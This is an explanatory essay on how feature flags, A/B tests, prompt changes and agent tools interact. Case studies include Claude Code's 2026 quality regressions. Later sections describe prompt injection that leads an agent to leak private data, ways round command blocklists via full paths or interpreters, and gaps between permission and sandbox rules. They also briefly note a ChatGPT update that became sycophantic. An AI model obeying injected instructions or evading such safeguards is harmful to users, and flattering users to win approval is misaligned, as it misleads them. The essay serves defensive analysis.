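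If the developers fix the crash, the tester has to repeat the run to find the wrong prices. If they forbid A and B together instead, the tester needs a new array, and its extra run 100 will show the wrong prices. Arrays that include each pair several times offer some protection, because the second fault may also appear in a run that doesn't crash.

One fault seems to have hidden another in some JHipster configurations. According to Halin and colleagues, MariaDB and Gradle occur together in 4,248 configurations (16.179%). All of them failed, but the researchers attribute only 3,519 of the failures to this pair. The other 729 presumably failed because of one of the other faults. This did no harm because the researchers had results for every configuration, including thousands that showed the pair failing. A pairwise array may include a rare pair in only one run, where another fault could hide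 the pair's failure.

A failing run doesn't show which pair of flag settings caused the failure. Suppose only the second run fails in the six-run array for ten flags. That run contains 45 pairs of settings, and 30 of them also occur in runs that passed. Any of the other 15 could be the cause, even if the tester is sure that only two flags are involved, and the tester needs more runs to tell them apart. Halin and colleagues found that a developer could usually identify the cause in JHipster from the error message, but they warn that this can be much harder in other programs.

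Some failures also depend on timing. If a combination fails in only one of every ten runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the failure, and a tester would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that combinatorial testing may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. They give the example of the Mars Pathfinder probe, which failed in 1997 after a complex series of events in which important processes blocked each other.

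Feature flags can change while a program runs, so the order of the changes can matter. A program might work if an operator turns on A and then B, but fail if B comes first. Both orders end in the same configuration, so a covering array doesn't distinguish between them. If the operator only turns flags on, two runs can test both orders of every pair. One run turns on all the flags in some order, and the other turns them on in reverse. But two runs won't cover every order of three flags, or cases where someone turns a flag on, off and on again.

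Changing a flag during a run can produce a state that no row of a covering array includes, because each row gives a flag only one value. Chrome, for example, often checks a stored copy of a flag's value instead of the flag itself. If an operator turns off such a flag, one part of a running program may still use the old value while another part already uses the new one.

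## What staged rollouts and live traffic reveal about combinations

Developers who can't test every combination of flags before release often rely on a staged rollout to catch what they missed. This works well when a single flag causes the fault, but early in the rollout very few users have two new flags on together.

### How many users have both flags on

Suppose a program has a million users, and two teams each turn on a flag for a random 1% of them. Each flag reaches 10,000 people, and 1% of those, or 100 people, also have the other flag. With a third flag at 1%, only one person on average has all three, and there is a 37% chance that nobody does.

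| Share of users for each flag | Users with one particular flag on | Users with two on | Users with three on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 62,500 | 15,625 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Now suppose the first two flags together destroy a file for one in every 100 people who have both. At the 1% stage, about one person loses a file, and neither team is likely to connect the loss with its own flag. Both flags pass their checks, and once both reach 100%, 10,000 people lose files.

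The order of the rollouts affects which combinations get tested. If flag A reaches 100% before B starts, all 10,000 people in B's first stage have both flags on, and the combination gets a proper trial. But nobody has B on and A off, which is the state everyone would enter if an operator turned A off in an emergency. A holdback group, which keeps the old behaviour after everyone else has the new one, would put a few users in that state. Google sometimes uses a holdback of 1% of users or fewer to study a Chrome feature's long-term effects. Two separate holdback groups of 1% overlap as rarely as two rollouts at 1%.

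If 100 independent flags are each on for 1% of users, about 37% of users have none on, another 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. If each flag is on for 50% of users, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) equally likely configurations. Even if everyone on Earth used the program, the chance that at least two people had the same configuration would be about one in 40 billion.

When each flag is on for 50% of users, live traffic therefore covers small combinations very well. Each user is like one run of a covering array built by coin toss, so the formula for such arrays applies. With a million users and 100 flags, every combination of settings of up to 14 flags is almost certain to occur, which is far more than laboratory tests cover. But customers are doing the testing, and the developers learn of a failure only if their measurements record it or someone complains.

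### How a program decides who gets a flag

A program doesn't need to store a list of the users who have each flag. It can work out the answer each time:

```
bucket = hash(userId + "new-search") % 100
isOn = bucket < 1
```

A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The remainder after dividing that number by 100 puts each user in one of 100 buckets. In a 1% rollout, the users in bucket 0 get the new search. To widen the rollout to 5%, the team changes the 1 to a 5, and the first users keep the feature.

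The text added to the user's identifier, here "new-search", is called the salt. If every flag has its own salt, a user's bucket for one flag is independent of their bucket for another. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) uses data from a platform that used a different hash function for each of three overlapping experiments, which produced eight combinations with roughly 258,000 users in each.

If developers leave out the salt or use the same one everywhere, every flag has the same buckets. Two flags at 1% then reach the same 10,000 people, 100 times as many as would get both with separate salts. This can be useful if a team wants to release two features as a unit. But because nobody has just one of the flags, the team can't tell which is responsible if something breaks, and it won't see failures that need one on and the other off. The same people also receive every unfinished feature.

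The problem is harder to spot when the shares differ. Suppose A is on for 10% of users and B for 50%, with the same salt. Every user who has A also has B, but most users without A don't have B. When A's team compares its users with the rest, it also measures part of B's effect.

Separate salts make the flags' settings independent, but users' behaviour can still link the flags. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes two notification experiments at LinkedIn. In the first experiment, about 4% of people without the change ever reached the part of the product that the second experiment altered, compared with 21% of people with the change. This resembles a control dependency in code, except that one feature led people to the other.

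### Layers and mutual exclusion

Sometimes two experiments, which developers call A/B tests, should not reach the same person. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) gives the example of one team that tests red text in an advertisement while another tests a red background. Each change may be an improvement on its own, but anyone who gets both can't read the text.

The simplest protection against untested combinations is to allow each user into only one experiment, but the supply of users runs out quickly. *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* (Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, 2024) reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing could run only about a hundred experiments at once under that rule.

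Google's answer was to sort experiments into layers, as Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2010) described in *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure*. Experiments that change related things, such as the two colours, go into the same layer, and each user can be in only one experiment per layer. Each layer has its own salt, so a user's place in one layer doesn't affect their place in another. With nine experiments, the choices compare like this:

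| Arrangement | Share of users available to each experiment | Pairs of experiments that one user can be in |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment per user | 1/9 | 0 |
| Three layers of three | 1/3 | 27 |
| All nine open to everyone | All | 36 |

Layers prevent only nine of the 36 pairs from running together, yet each experiment loses two thirds of its possible users. The method also requires someone to know in advance which experiments might clash.

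Mutual exclusion protects users only while the experiments run. No user has both changes then, so the experiments can't show how they work together. If both experiments succeed, both teams launch their changes, and everyone gets the untested combination. *Avoiding interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) makes this point with the example of two teams whose colour changes together make a button too pink to read. The conflict is in the product, so it would exist even if the teams had never run an experiment. Someone needs to test the winning versions together before the second launch.

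### How often do simultaneous A/B tests interact?

Large platforms start hundreds of A/B tests a day and typically don't try all their combinations (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Deep-Learning-Based Causal Inference for Large-Scale Combinatorial Experiments*). If interactions between tests were common and strong, many of the tests' results would be misleading. Microsoft's experimentation team looked for such interactions and found almost none.

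The team chose four major products, each running hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. These products did not keep their tests apart, so a user could be in any combination of them. For each product, the team examined every pair of tests running on a single day. For each pair, it measured one test's effect separately among users in the other test's control group and among users who had the other test's change. If two tests don't interact, the two results should differ only by chance.

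The team repeated this for every metric, which gave hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Thousands of these would look significant by chance, so the team corrected for the number of comparisons. After the correction, three products showed no interactions, and the fourth showed them in 0.002% of comparisons. No change in those comparisons clearly helped one group and clearly harmed the other.

This is good evidence that most features have about the same average effect whatever else is being tested. Microsoft acknowledges that the method could miss small interactions, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other, but a difference that small would rarely change a launch decision.

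Live tests can miss rare but severe failures. Suppose two changes together destroy a document for one in 10,000 people who have both. In a test that splits a million users evenly into four groups, 250,000 have both changes and 25 of them lose a document. If 1% of users report some error anyway, each group has about 2,500 reports, and that number varies by about 50 through chance, so 25 more would not stand out. If a billion users had both changes, 100,000 of them would lose a document. A pair of changes that crashed the program for everyone would be easy to see, but it would seldom appear in a one-day sample because someone would probably have stopped one of the tests already.

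Abbasi and colleagues found many more interactions at an e-commerce company. They studied 27 experiments over four months, with data from nearly 1.8 billion visits. For each experiment, they took the 50 other changes that its users encountered most often and tested whether each altered the experiment's effect on purchases. On average, 21.4% did so at a significance level where chance alone would produce about 5%. After they allowed for the other changes, the estimated effect differed significantly from the usual estimate in 71% of the experiments, and most of the usual estimates were too favourable.

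The two studies counted different things. Microsoft's figure of one in 50,000 covers all pairs and all metrics, including pairs with no obvious connection, and counts only the interactions left after a strict correction. Abbasi and colleagues selected the changes that users met most often together, looked only at purchases and used a 5% significance level for each comparison. With so many visits, even a tiny interaction can be statistically significant.

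Their method may also overstate the number. It records whether a visitor actually saw each of the other changes, which isn't random. A shopper who reaches the checkout page is more likely to see a checkout experiment and also more likely to buy. Some apparent interactions could therefore reflect differences between visits. The study controls for users' characteristics, which helps, but these may not capture how far a person got on a particular visit. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* that interactions "can be common in practice", but their evidence is largely the same case study.

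But some interactions are large. On a LinkedIn subscription page, a team tested four new versions of the wording and two new page designs at the same time. When the designs were analysed alone, the better one raised the conversion rate (the share of visitors who took the desired step) by 26.2%. This figure averages over all five versions of the wording, a mixture that would not exist after launch. For the old wording alone, Hosseini calculated an increase of 48.6%.

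| Wording | Design | Change in conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Old | New | +48.6% |
| New | Old | +62.3% |
| New | New | +96.0% |

We can call this an interaction only if we know what the result would be without one. *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) multiplies the two effects, so increases of 5% and 10% should give 15.5% together. LinkedIn's two changes should have given 141% by that rule, or 111% if the effects were added. Each change helped less when the other was present. Hosseini transformed the metric to protect confidential data, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. The two changes together were still the best choice, and the team launched them.

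LinkedIn runs this analysis only when somebody asks for it, because calculating it in advance for every pair or larger group would take too much computing. Wen and colleagues propose a method that needs less data. In their example, a checkout page with 10 colours, 5 payment flows, 6 pop-ups and 4 layouts has 1,200 combinations. The method tests some of these and predicts the results of the others, assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the results. It could well find a profitable combination, but it would be little help in finding a single combination that crashes, because the crash would not show up in results from similar combinations.

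### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began to investigate complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
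| Earlier reasoning deleted again and again | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions with the same two models, once they had been idle for over an hour |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was much faster at medium effort and only slightly less capable on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could have switched back to high, but most kept the default even after the company made the setting more visible. The change was an unpopular trade-off rather than a bug, and it had this effect on its own, not in combination with another change.

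The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. It also stores a processed copy of the conversation, a cache, to make the next request cheaper. This copy expires when a session is idle. After an hour's break the program would have to process everything again anyway, so engineers decided to delete the old reasoning first and make the request smaller. The program should have done this once. In effect, it did the following:

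```
if (idleMinutes > 60) { deleteReasoning = true; }
if (deleteReasoning) { keepOnlyLatestReasoning(); }
```

Nothing set `deleteReasoning` back to false, so the program deleted the earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. The model kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also made the next request miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

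The change that caused the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find the cause.

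The display change interacted with the deletion code, because the deletion code's effect depended on whether the display change was on. Similarly, the `trim-spaces` flag in the earlier example kept a crash in the new search from appearing. An engineer who tested the deletion code with the display change on would usually have seen nothing wrong. Even with it off, the engineer would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it for several turns to see the problem.

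The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program gives the model before the user's request. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the new line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. The company found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests and released the line with Opus 4.7.

During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line. The company says the line harmed coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

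The harm may well depend on a combination, but the 3% figure doesn't establish that. Removing one line from the full prompt shows how much the line matters when all the others are present. To show that the harm needs a combination, the engineers would also have to add the line to a prompt without the other changes and find that it did little or no damage. Anthropic does not report such a result. The line may have been harmful by itself in a way the first set of tests didn't measure.

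### Interactions and changes that merely overlap

The three changes together looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline, but that doesn't by itself show that they interacted. The word limits could hardly have interacted with the other two, because they arrived six days after Anthropic fixed the deletion bug. Only the lower effort and the deletion bug overlapped, for about twelve days. During that time a user might have had either problem, both or neither, depending on their settings and whether they took long breaks.

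Suppose Claude Code normally completed 80% of tasks, lower effort alone reduced this to 76%, and the deletion bug alone reduced it to 70%. If the effects just added up, users with both problems would complete 66%. If they completed only 50%, the two changes would have made each other's effects worse. Measuring completion rates with neither change, each change alone, and both together would show whether the changes interact. Researchers have done this in controlled tests of other agents' tools and prompts.

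Users' reports and session logs can show that behaviour has changed, but to attribute the change to a particular setting, an analyst also needs to know which settings each session had. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that people described very different symptoms depending on when they used the program and which features they relied on. It also cites an independent audit of 6,852 session files and nearly 235,000 tool calls, in which Stella Laurenzo found that the model had begun to edit code before studying it and was reasoning less deeply.

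In 2025, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large cause and blamed "a combination of shifts in behavior over time" and smaller faults. Here "combination" means several causes at once, and the description doesn't imply that any of them depended on another.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* suggests something closer to an interaction between changes. In April 2025 the company updated a ChatGPT model with several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Together they may have made the model too eager to please. OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small group of users, but it judged the results by aggregate measures such as how often people clicked thumbs up, and a flattering model can do well on that measure. This explanation was OpenAI's early assessment.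 The changes could also have produced the result without interacting, if several of them had small effects in the same direction.

### Anthropic's promised changes

After the Claude Code investigation, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of the program instead of the version for testing new features. This addresses the same kind of mismatch Harrelson complained about in Chrome's tests. It might not have exposed the deletion bug, because the display change also hid that bug in the public version.

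The company will also run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and continue to measure the effect of each line. Removing one line at a time can miss the effects of combinations, just as flipping one flag at a time can. If either of two lines is enough to make the answers too short, removing just one changes nothing, and both lines look harmless.

Anthropic has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to inspect, and has told its developers to limit any change meant for one model to that model. The company tested its automated reviewer on the faulty deletion code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not, so Anthropic is giving the reviewer access to more repositories.

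Anthropic promised a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable. A waiting period gives slow problems time to appear, including those that occur only after a session has been idle. A gradual rollout lets the company compare users who have the change with users who don't, which could reveal a 3% drop that no individual would notice. If the drop occurs only in combination with a second new feature, and each feature is rolled out to 1% of users, only one in 100 users in the first rollout will have both, and the average for that group will fall by 0.03%.

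## How tool flags combine into an agent's capability set

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints did not affect the agent's tools, but users can turn those on and off too, with rules that act as feature flags. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, a rule that denies Claude Code the Bash tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, hides that tool from the model entirely.

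An agent's capability set is everything it can do with the tools that are turned on. A list of those tools doesn't show the whole set, because the agent can pass what one tool returns to another. An agent that can read a spreadsheet and send e-mail, for example, can also e-mail the spreadsheet.

### A leak that needs three tools

Suppose an agent has three tools, each with its own flag. One reads the user's private files, one brings in text from web pages, and one sends messages. To keep the example simple, the web tool only delivers pages and can't send anything out. Each tool gives the agent one basic capability, and two rules add more:

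```
private files + web text
    -> an outsider can pick out private data

an outsider can pick out private data + messages
    -> leak
```

The first rule holds because language models follow instructions in any text they receive. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence, and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the page. An attacker can therefore write a web page that tells the agent to look up the user's passwords. This attack is called prompt injection. Under the second rule, a message can carry the data to the attacker.

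The capability set starts with the basic capabilities of the tools that are on. Each round adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all in the set, and the process ends when a round adds nothing new. The final set is called the closure. With all three tools on, the first round adds the outsider's control over private data, the second adds the leak, and the third adds nothing.

| Private files | Web text | Messages | What is possible |
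|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Nothing |
| On | Off | Off | Reading private files |
| Off | On | Off | Reading web pages |
| Off | Off | On | Sending messages |
| On | On | Off | A web page can direct the agent to private data, but the data can't get out |
| On | Off | On | The agent can send private data, but no web page can tell it to |
| Off | On | On | A web page can influence messages, but there is no private data to put in them |
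| On | On | On | A web page can make the agent send private data to an attacker |

Only the last state permits the leak. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". In the weeks before his article, researchers had reported such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and a GitHub server that agents use as a tool. Companies usually responded by blocking the way to send data out, which amounts to turning off the third flag. They can't do this for users who combine tools from several makers, so Willison advises those users to avoid the combination.

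The four-run pairwise array from earlier (000, 011, 101 and 110) omits this state, so the leak can't occur in any of its runs. Swapping on and off throughout gives 111, 100, 010 and 001, which also covers every pair and includes the state where the leak is possible. A tester who asks only for pairwise coverage could get either array. Even in run 111, the leak will appear only if a test page contains an attacker's instructions.

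If an agent doesn't read web text, a web page can't instruct it to leak private data, but the agent can still leak data by mistake. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can list calendar events, change them and send e-mail. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting, and agrees to move the meeting. The agent then e-mails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. Doshi and colleagues compare this to feature interactions in other software. This kind of leak requires only access to private data and a way to send messages, so any pairwise array includes a run in which it could happen.

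### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that sets of capabilities can each be safe and yet be unsafe together. The proof needs only a few definitions:

```
V        all the capabilities
(S, T)   a rule: when everything in S is present, add everything in T
cl(A)    the closure of A: A itself plus all that the rules add
F        the forbidden capabilities

A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F.
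```

Capabilities joined by such rules form a directed hypergraph. Unlike an edge in an ordinary graph, a single rule can start from several capabilities at once.

The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, and one example proves it. Suppose there are three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u1 and u2 together give f. The closure of {u1} is just {u1}, because the rule also needs u2, so {u1} is safe. {u2} is safe for the same reason. But the closure of {u1, u2} is {u1, u2, f}, so the union is unsafe.

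For example, u1 could be the ability to read a customer database, u2 the ability to send e-mail to outsiders, and f the ability to send customer data to outsiders. A reviewer who examines the two tools separately would find nothing wrong with either.

An ordinary graph can't express this. In Spera's capability graphs, an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough for v. Anything that A and B reach together is therefore at the end of a chain of arrows from a single capability in A or B. This makes the closure of the union equal to the union of the two closures, so combining two safe sets always gives a safe set. An arrow into f from u1 or u2 would make f reachable, but it would also make that one capability unsafe alone. We could add a node for "u1 and u2", but it would have to be reachable only when both are present, which is the rule for a hypergraph.

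Another kind of graph has a line between any two tools that must not be on together. One line is enough for Spera's counterexample, which is a two-way failure even though it involves three capabilities. But lines can't describe the three-tool leak correctly, because a graph with no lines permits the leak, and any line that prevents it also forbids a harmless pair. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) gives this reason for recording dangerous combinations in a hypergraph, where one edge can join three or more components. Its experiments found three-way failures in which every pair was safe.

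Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians know the same effect from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless privileges can combine into dangerous ones. The theorem shows only that checking each part can't guarantee that the whole is safe, not that combinations are usually unsafe. In Spera's main example, an agent booking a trip to Paris starts with the parsed request and the traveller's profile, and eight rules give it ten more capabilities in five rounds. Finding the best price, for instance, requires the profile, the available flights and the available hotels together. People give agents several tools so that they can combine capabilities in this way.

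*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar result about what agents do. In one example, sender 1 sends the number 1 and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2. Each of the four agents is harmless alone.

No list of approved agents can correctly classify every pair of these agents, if two agents count as safe together exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 would also count as safe together, and they are not.

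Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Safe Skills Collide* that Spera's theorem doesn't establish how often dangerous combinations occur among real tools, or whether a model acts on one when it has the chance. They set out to measure both. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks had a step that needed several capabilities at once, but this measures how often ordinary work depends on combinations, not how often combinations are dangerous.

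The theorem also takes the rules as given. If nobody has written down that two tools together can delete a backup, the closure won't contain that capability. Spera lists learning such rules from agents' logs as an open problem.

### What an agent can reach and what it does

Turning on another tool never removes anything from the closure, because every rule that applied before still applies. The state with every tool on therefore reaches everything that any other state can reach. The eight built-in tools mentioned earlier can form 256 sets, and if the closure for all eight together contains nothing forbidden, all 256 sets are safe.

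The calculation is quick even with many tools, because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of capabilities plus the total length of the rules. Spera's algorithm keeps a counter for each rule, starting at the number of conditions in the rule. Whenever a capability becomes available, the algorithm lowers the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's results to the set.

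This works because the rules, unlike some failures of ordinary feature flags, never require anything to be off.

If the all-on state can reach something forbidden, the next step is to find the smallest sets of tools that can. A set qualifies if it is unsafe but removing any one of its tools makes it safe. Checking a set of 20 tools this way takes at most 21 closures. Spera classes this check as coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known, but this procedure is fast. The search is difficult because there can be a great many such sets.

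An agent's capability set limits what it can do, but what it does within those limits depends on the model, the user's request and the text the model reads. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its documentation for Claude Code. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do, but the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and the prompt can't change them.

An agent with more tools may not do more. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, and varied which skills (installable bundles of instructions and scripts) the prompt included. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, but in only 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that supplied the abilities needed. They agreed in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, so the particular combination seems to have mattered little. The models had no tools to run in this test, so it measured only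 their willingness.

Extra tools can also change which tool an agent chooses for the same request, an effect that *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calls distraction. Several of the studies summarised in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the list of tools grew or as similar tools were added. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) suggests that near-duplicate tools are one reason. When a library of scientific tools grew from 100 to 500, near-duplicates could crowd the right tool out of the search results, or confuse the model even when the search found it.

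Adding tools to an agent's capability set can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the model. *TimeART* (2026) tested two models on questions about time series. When the number of tools rose from 5 to 21, the accuracy of an ordinary model fell from 43.5% to 40.3%, while that of a model trained to use those tools rose from 48.5% to 57.1%.

Other studies found smaller or less certain effects. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), showing agents every tool instead of only those chosen for the task lowered their success rate by 2.9 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as more tools became available, but the tasks with more tools were also harder. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found little evidence that tools consistently helped two vision agents solve more problems. The agents often called tools on problems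 they could already solve without them.

These studies measured success at ordinary tasks, but distraction could affect leaks too. Suppose an agent with only the three tools from the example obeys a malicious web page 30% of the time. With 40 tools on, it often picks a different tool and obeys only 5% of the time. The probability of seeing no leak in 20 trials would then be 36% with the larger set, but less than 0.1% with the three tools alone. A tester who ran only the all-on state could easily miss the leak, even though that state includes everything the smaller set can reach.

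Safeguards cause a different problem, because turning them on usually reduces what an agent can do. Suppose the example gets a fourth flag that makes the agent ask before it sends anything:

```
if (flagIsOn("confirm-sends") && !userApproves(message)) {
  return;
}
send(message);
```

The leak needs the user's approval when all four flags are on, but not when the three tools are on and `confirm-sends` is off. Capability is therefore greatest when every tool is on and every safeguard is off. A flag's name may also be misleading about whether turning it on adds or removes a safeguard. For example, turning on Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode removes one.

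A safeguard's effect can also depend on the other tools. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation get used to them. A user who sees one request a day may read it carefully, but if ten other tools also require approval, the same user may approve everything, and the confirmation flag will prevent less even though it is still on.

Predicting behaviour is also much harder than computing a closure. Franco and Gershenson prove that if an agent's tools can run indefinitely, no method can decide for every agent whether it will run a dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, a tester could in principle simulate the agent until it stops or repeats itself, but in the worst case this takes far too many steps. The proofs use agents built to be hard to predict, so they don't show that typical agents are equally hard.

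### When tools overlap

In the three-tool example, each flag's name describes exactly what its tool can do, but real tools overlap. Claude Code's WebFetch tool downloads web pages. Anthropic points out that even with WebFetch off, the model can reach any address if Bash is on, using commands such as `curl` or `wget`. Web access is therefore possible in three of the four states of these two flags. Turning off only one doesn't remove it, just as deleting one of two prompt lines that each shorten the answers still leaves the answers short.

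Suppose we add Bash to the earlier example. Bash can read files, download pages and send data, so it can supply everything the leak needs. Without further restrictions, the leak is possible in all eight states with Bash on, however the other flags are set, and in one state with it off. Adding Bash therefore raises the total from one of eight states to nine of 16.

Blocking individual commands helps less than it seems to. A rule against `curl` matches the text of the command, so it misses the same program when the model calls it by its full path or starts it through another shell. Franco and Gershenson describe the general problem, which is that if a list of approved tools includes an interpreter, the agent can run a dangerous program that isn't on the list by passing it to the interpreter as data.

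Unlike the web tool in the example, real ones usually let the agent choose the address, and an address can carry information. An attacker could put instructions on a page telling the agent to request an address on the attacker's site that ends with the user's password. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can pass on data this way. Access to private files and the web is then enough for the leak. This makes it a two-way failure, and run 110 in the four-run array includes that combination.

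Some tools supply all three ingredients on their own. In the attack on the GitHub server, the same tool could read private code, read public issues that anyone can write, and publish the private code in a proposed change. An e-mail tool that can both read and send messages has the same problem, because an attacker can write to the user. A tester who judged risk only by the number of tools turned on would rate these settings the safest.

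Permission names can mislead too. In Claude Code, a rule that allows the agent to edit certain files also allows it to read them, according to Anthropic's tools reference. Its safeguards against reading files have gaps in different places. A permission rule can deny access to a file, and so can the sandbox, which restricts Bash commands through the operating system. Anthropic's documentation and a guide from the University of Vermont describe what each one covers:

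| How the agent tries to read the file | Permission rule only | Sandbox rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Read tool | Blocked | Not blocked |
| The command `cat` in Bash | Blocked | Blocked |
| A Python script run from Bash | Not blocked | Blocked |

Closing all three routes takes both safeguards, unless Bash or the Read tool is off. A tester who tries only `cat` may decide that one safeguard is enough, because either one blocks that command.

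There are also more dangerous sets when several tools provide the same capability. If four tools can each read private data, another four can bring in untrusted text and another four can send data out, then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sets of three tools permit the leak. Turning off one of the 12 tools still leaves 48 of those sets.

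## Experiments that combine agent tools, skills, prompts and memory

Counting the tool sets that permit a leak shows only what an agent could do, so researchers run the same agent with different parts turned on and off and compare what it actually does.

Two parts have four states: neither on (00), only the first (10), only the second (01) and both (11). Let y be the result in each state, such as the share of tasks completed. Turning on the second part changes the result by y01 − y00 when the first is off and by y11 − y10 when it is on. The difference between these two changes is the interaction contrast:

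```
(y11 − y10) − (y01 − y00)  =  y11 − y10 − y01 + y00
```

The contrast is zero if each part has the same effect whether or not the other is on.

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, tested all eight states of an agent with three tools. The agent translates theorems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One tool returns the error messages of Lean's compiler, another looks up names in Lean's library, and the third asks a specialised model for a draft. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, tried the same 400 theorems in each state. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and two judge models both found that it meant the same as the original. With the drafting tool off, the results were:

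| Error messages | Name lookup | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 19.75% |
| On | Off | 61.25% |
| Off | On | 33.00% |
| On | On | 62.00% |

Name lookup adds 13.25 points when the error messages are off but only 0.75 when they are on, so the contrast is −12.5 points. The compiler already reports wrong names, so the lookup tool adds little. Even with both tools on, 38% of the theorems failed, so there was still room for improvement.

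The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the model had a single attempt in the state with no tools but could keep trying in the others. With the drafting tool on, all four states allow repeated attempts, and the contrast is −9.75. The 2.75-point difference between the two contrasts measures how much the interaction between error messages and name lookup depends on the drafting tool. With 400 theorems, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

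### Experiments that skip some states

Many studies test each part of an agent alone and then all the parts together. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, did this with a coding agent's harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, skills and tools. On Qwen3.7-Max, a set of file tools raised the score on a program-writing benchmark by 4.57 points, and task-specific helper agents raised it by 5.91. Compressing the conversation lowered it by 4.86, apparently because the model lost details it needed later. With all the components on, the score rose by 7.37.

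That is less than the sum of the two best components' gains, but the harmful components could account for the shortfall without any interaction. The researchers would have had to test the components in pairs to find out which ones interact. Anthropic's test of its Claude Code prompt also left pairs untested, because it removed one line at a time from the full version.

The combined effect is sometimes close to the sum of the separate effects. *SkillFusion* (2026) tested three problems that arise when a model follows several skills at once. Contradictory instructions lowered success on programming tasks by 10.7 points, repeated instructions by 6.5 and competing preferences by 4.7, which sum to 21.9. All three together lowered it by 19.2.

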